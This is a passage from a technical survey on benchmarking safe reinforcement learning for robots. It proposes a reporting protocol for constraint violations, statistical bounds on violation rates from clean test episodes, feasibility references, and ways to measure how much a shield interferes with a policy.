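The final results cover eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, or 24 combinations, with ten seeds each. The ordinary Lagrangian method stayed within the average budget of 25 in 96% of the combinations but had the best return among safe methods in only two. P3O was safe in 71% and had the best return among safe methods in eight. Sauté was safe in only 25%, the lowest share of the seven constrained methods. Meeting an almost-sure budget would also meet the average one, so Sauté missed its own target, and averaging cannot explain its low share.

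### A reporting protocol

The following protocol combines these measures with others from earlier sections. It is a synthesis, not an existing standard. For each algorithm, researchers would report:

- the any-violation rate, with the number of test episodes
- the worst violation depth in each episode, including the maximum over all episodes
- the full distribution of episodic costs, from which readers can calculate CVaR or the share over any budget
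- violations during training, as a count of unsafe episodes and a total cost, with EMCC where long unsafe stretches matter
- return, compared only among policies that meet the same limit
- all of the above at a budget of zero and at one or more positive budgets

Two hypothetical policies that drive a robot past hazards in 1,000-step episodes can both have a mean cost of 20 but violate the constraint very differently. Policy D enters the edge of a hazard for 20 steps in every episode, never more than 1 centimeter deep. Policy E avoids all hazards in 98% of episodes, but in the other 2% it gets stuck 25 centimeters inside one for the whole episode.

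| Measure | Policy D | Policy E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | 20 | 20 |
| Any-violation rate | 100% | 2% |
| Episodes over a budget of 25 | 0% | 2% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 20 | 200 |
| Deepest violation | 1 cm | 25 cm |
| Average depth score, with 10 cm as the severe level | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Unsafe episodes in training | 10,000 of 10,000 | 3,000 of 10,000 |
| Average return | 24.0 | 21.6 |

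The usual protocol ranks D first because both policies meet the average budget and D earns more. As with policies A and B, only the steady policy, D, meets an almost-sure budget of 25, and only E meets a 5% chance constraint.

The two depth measures also give opposite rankings. E looks five times safer on the average depth score, which is calculated in the same way as VSI, because 98% of its episodes score zero, but the maximum shows that its failures are far deeper. An average over episodes can hide rare events even when each episode is scored by its worst moment, so the protocol includes both measures.

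The last item of the protocol requires new training runs with a budget of zero. If D's algorithm then learns to avoid hazards, D touched them only because its budget of 25 allowed it. If the newly trained policy still touches them, the algorithm has a problem that doesn't show up at a budget of 25.

Researchers also need to tune every method separately at each budget. In one CRAX task, changing one general PPO setting raised the returns of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS.

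### How many clean episodes a claim needs

Suppose a policy has a violation in a share p of episodes. The probability that n independent test episodes are all clean is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If each episode independently violates the constraint with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n episodes is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5% once np exceeds about 3. After n episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is therefore about 3/n, or exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

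| Clean test episodes | Upper bound on the violation rate | A test of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Hou and colleagues |
| 100 | 3.0% | Tetteh and Fleming |
| 128 | 2.3% | CRAX |
| 200 | 1.5% | SafeVLA-Bench, for one policy on one set of tabletop tasks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | |

A hundred episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above 3%. Claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such episodes, and a single violation among them raises the upper bound on the rate to about 0.16%.

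If any violations occur, a paper should report their rate with a two-sided confidence interval. Fan and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions that works for small samples. In their trial on a real robot arm, four of 26 successful runs were unsafe, a rate of 15% with a 95% interval from about 6% to 34%.

Simulation time is rarely an obstacle. Three thousand episodes of 1,000 steps total three million steps, less than a third of a typical ten-million-step training run. At the speeds Tomilin and colleagues measured, simulating them takes 3 to 9 seconds in CRAX and 3 to 17 minutes in Safety-Gymnasium.

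The bound applies to one policy, tested on layouts drawn independently from the same distribution. Researchers who choose the safest of several saved policies need new episodes for the final test, because the choice favors policies that got lucky in the earlier episodes. A claim about the algorithm also depends on the number of training runs. If five runs all produce safe policies, then by the same formula, up to 45% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one, compared with up to 26% if ten runs all produce safe policies.

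No finite number of episodes can prove almost-sure safety, because a policy with a small enough positive violation rate could complete them all without a violation. Results tables should therefore report certified and measured safety in separate columns. The first would give the theorem's guarantee and its assumptions, and the second would give the number of violations, the number of episodes and the upper bound on the violation rate.

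Suppose a shield and a Lagrangian policy each complete 3,000 episodes without a violation. Their measured results are the same, but only the shield has an entry in the certified column, a guarantee that holds if its model covers every disturbance. If the shield has even one violation, at least one of its assumptions is false or the software has a bug. A single column of percentages would omit this information.

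### A feasibility reference for each layout

A policy may violate a constraint because it is flawed or because the layout has no safe solution. All costs in HASARD are avoidable by design. For instance, when the platforms in Volcanic Venture change position, the agent is briefly invulnerable, so it does not lose health just because the floor moved.

Safety Gym's random layouts need a different kind of reference. A planner given the exact position of every object could search each test layout for a way to do the task without a violation, using the same robot and physics. If it finds one, the layout is feasible, and the planner's return shows what a safe policy can achieve there. If it doesn't, the layout may or may not be feasible, because the planner may have missed a solution.

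For example, suppose the planner solves 950 of 1,000 layouts, and a policy has violations in 70 layouts, including 45 that the planner did not solve. The policy's any-violation rate is 7% overall but 2.6% on the layouts known to be feasible. If objects also move at random, one safe run doesn't show that a robot can reliably stay safe, so the planner would have to run each layout many times.

Fan and colleagues estimate feasibility from the policies' results. For each task, they find the policy whose successful episodes were least often unsafe. In 26 of 58 tasks, even that policy had some unsafe successes, and in 15 tasks at least 20% of its successes were unsafe. When robots had to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful episode, under every policy, broke a rule. They note that this doesn't prove the violations were unavoidable. A better policy might avoid them, or the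 rule might not suit the task.

A budget can also be too easy to meet to test whether an agent respects the constraint. On two of the eight tasks at CRAX's easiest level, PPO finished within the budget of 25 even though it ignores costs. A reference should therefore include the cost of an unconstrained agent as well as the best safe return.

### Tracks by prior knowledge and the cost of intervention

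According to the survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), comparisons across fields were difficult because earlier safety environments had no common interface for giving algorithms the available knowledge of the system. At each reset, the safe-control-gym software used in the survey supplies the equations of motion, the constraint functions and the task's target as formulas that software can differentiate. A barrier function or a planner can use these formulas directly, and PPO can run without them.

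GP-MPC, one of the controllers tested, plans a few steps ahead with a model that it corrects from experience. Before any training, it performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, and it reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data they used. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to its prior model, even though they had deliberately set that model's parameters too high.

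GP-MPC and a learned barrier-function filter also needed far less data to reduce violations on the cart-pole. After training, however, PPO with a safety layer and no prior model satisfied the constraints about as well, so prior knowledge mainly reduced the amount of data needed on this small system.

Separate tracks would show what information each method uses. One could allow only observations and costs, a second could add signed margins, a third could add approximate equations of motion, and a fourth could add a backup controller or a set of states known to be safe. Expected-cost methods should be able to enter every track. For instance, a Lagrangian method with access to the margin could penalize coming within 5 centimeters of a hazard, and so learn to avoid the hazard before the first violation.

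Benchmarks should also measure how much a shield interferes with the policy. Return and safety alone are not enough, because a shield can overrule the policy at every step, as Goodall's did on Hopper. Researchers could report the share of steps on which the shield changes the action, the policy's return and violations with the shield switched off, and the return of the backup controller alone. Suppose a policy's return is 25 without its shield and 18 with it, while the backup controller's return is 17. The shield lowers the return by 7, and learning adds only 1 to the return of the backup controller.

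### How strict scoring can mislead

Ranking agents by violations alone favors those that do nothing. In the hardest version of HASARD's Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones in a room that periodically goes dark. PPO with costs subtracted from its reward picked up an average of 0.02 harmful items per episode, so at most 2% of its episodes had a violation. But it earned a reward of only 0.01, compared with 53 for unconstrained PPO. P3O earned 14 and picked up about four harmful items per episode. Ranking these methods by the share of episodes with any violation would almost certainly put the inactive agent first.

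Even if a benchmark compares returns only among policies that meet the safety limit, an inactive agent may rank first because no other policy meets it. The benchmark could include an inactive agent as a baseline and express each return as a share of the best known safe return. It could also require a minimum share, as long as its designers set the minimum before seeing any results.

Low returns also do not show that a task is impossible to do safely. Tomilin and colleagues trained the PID Lagrangian method directly on the hardest level of Remedy Rush, where its return was 6.7. With the same amount of training spread over all three levels, its return was 18.8 at a similar cost, so much of the first agent's apparent caution was a failure to learn.

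Strict scoring is also wrong for soft constraints such as wear. Each task's designer therefore has to state what the cost represents before anyone can choose which column to rank by.

In tracks with a model, a good result may only reflect a good model. Benchmarks can test this by making the model progressively less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues changed the length of the pole on a cart-pole, the model-based controllers seemed less affected than PPO. They thus kept their advantage with an inaccurate model, but a cart-pole has only four state variables and known equations. Repeating the test on a walking robot would show whether the advantage extends to systems that are hard to model accurately.
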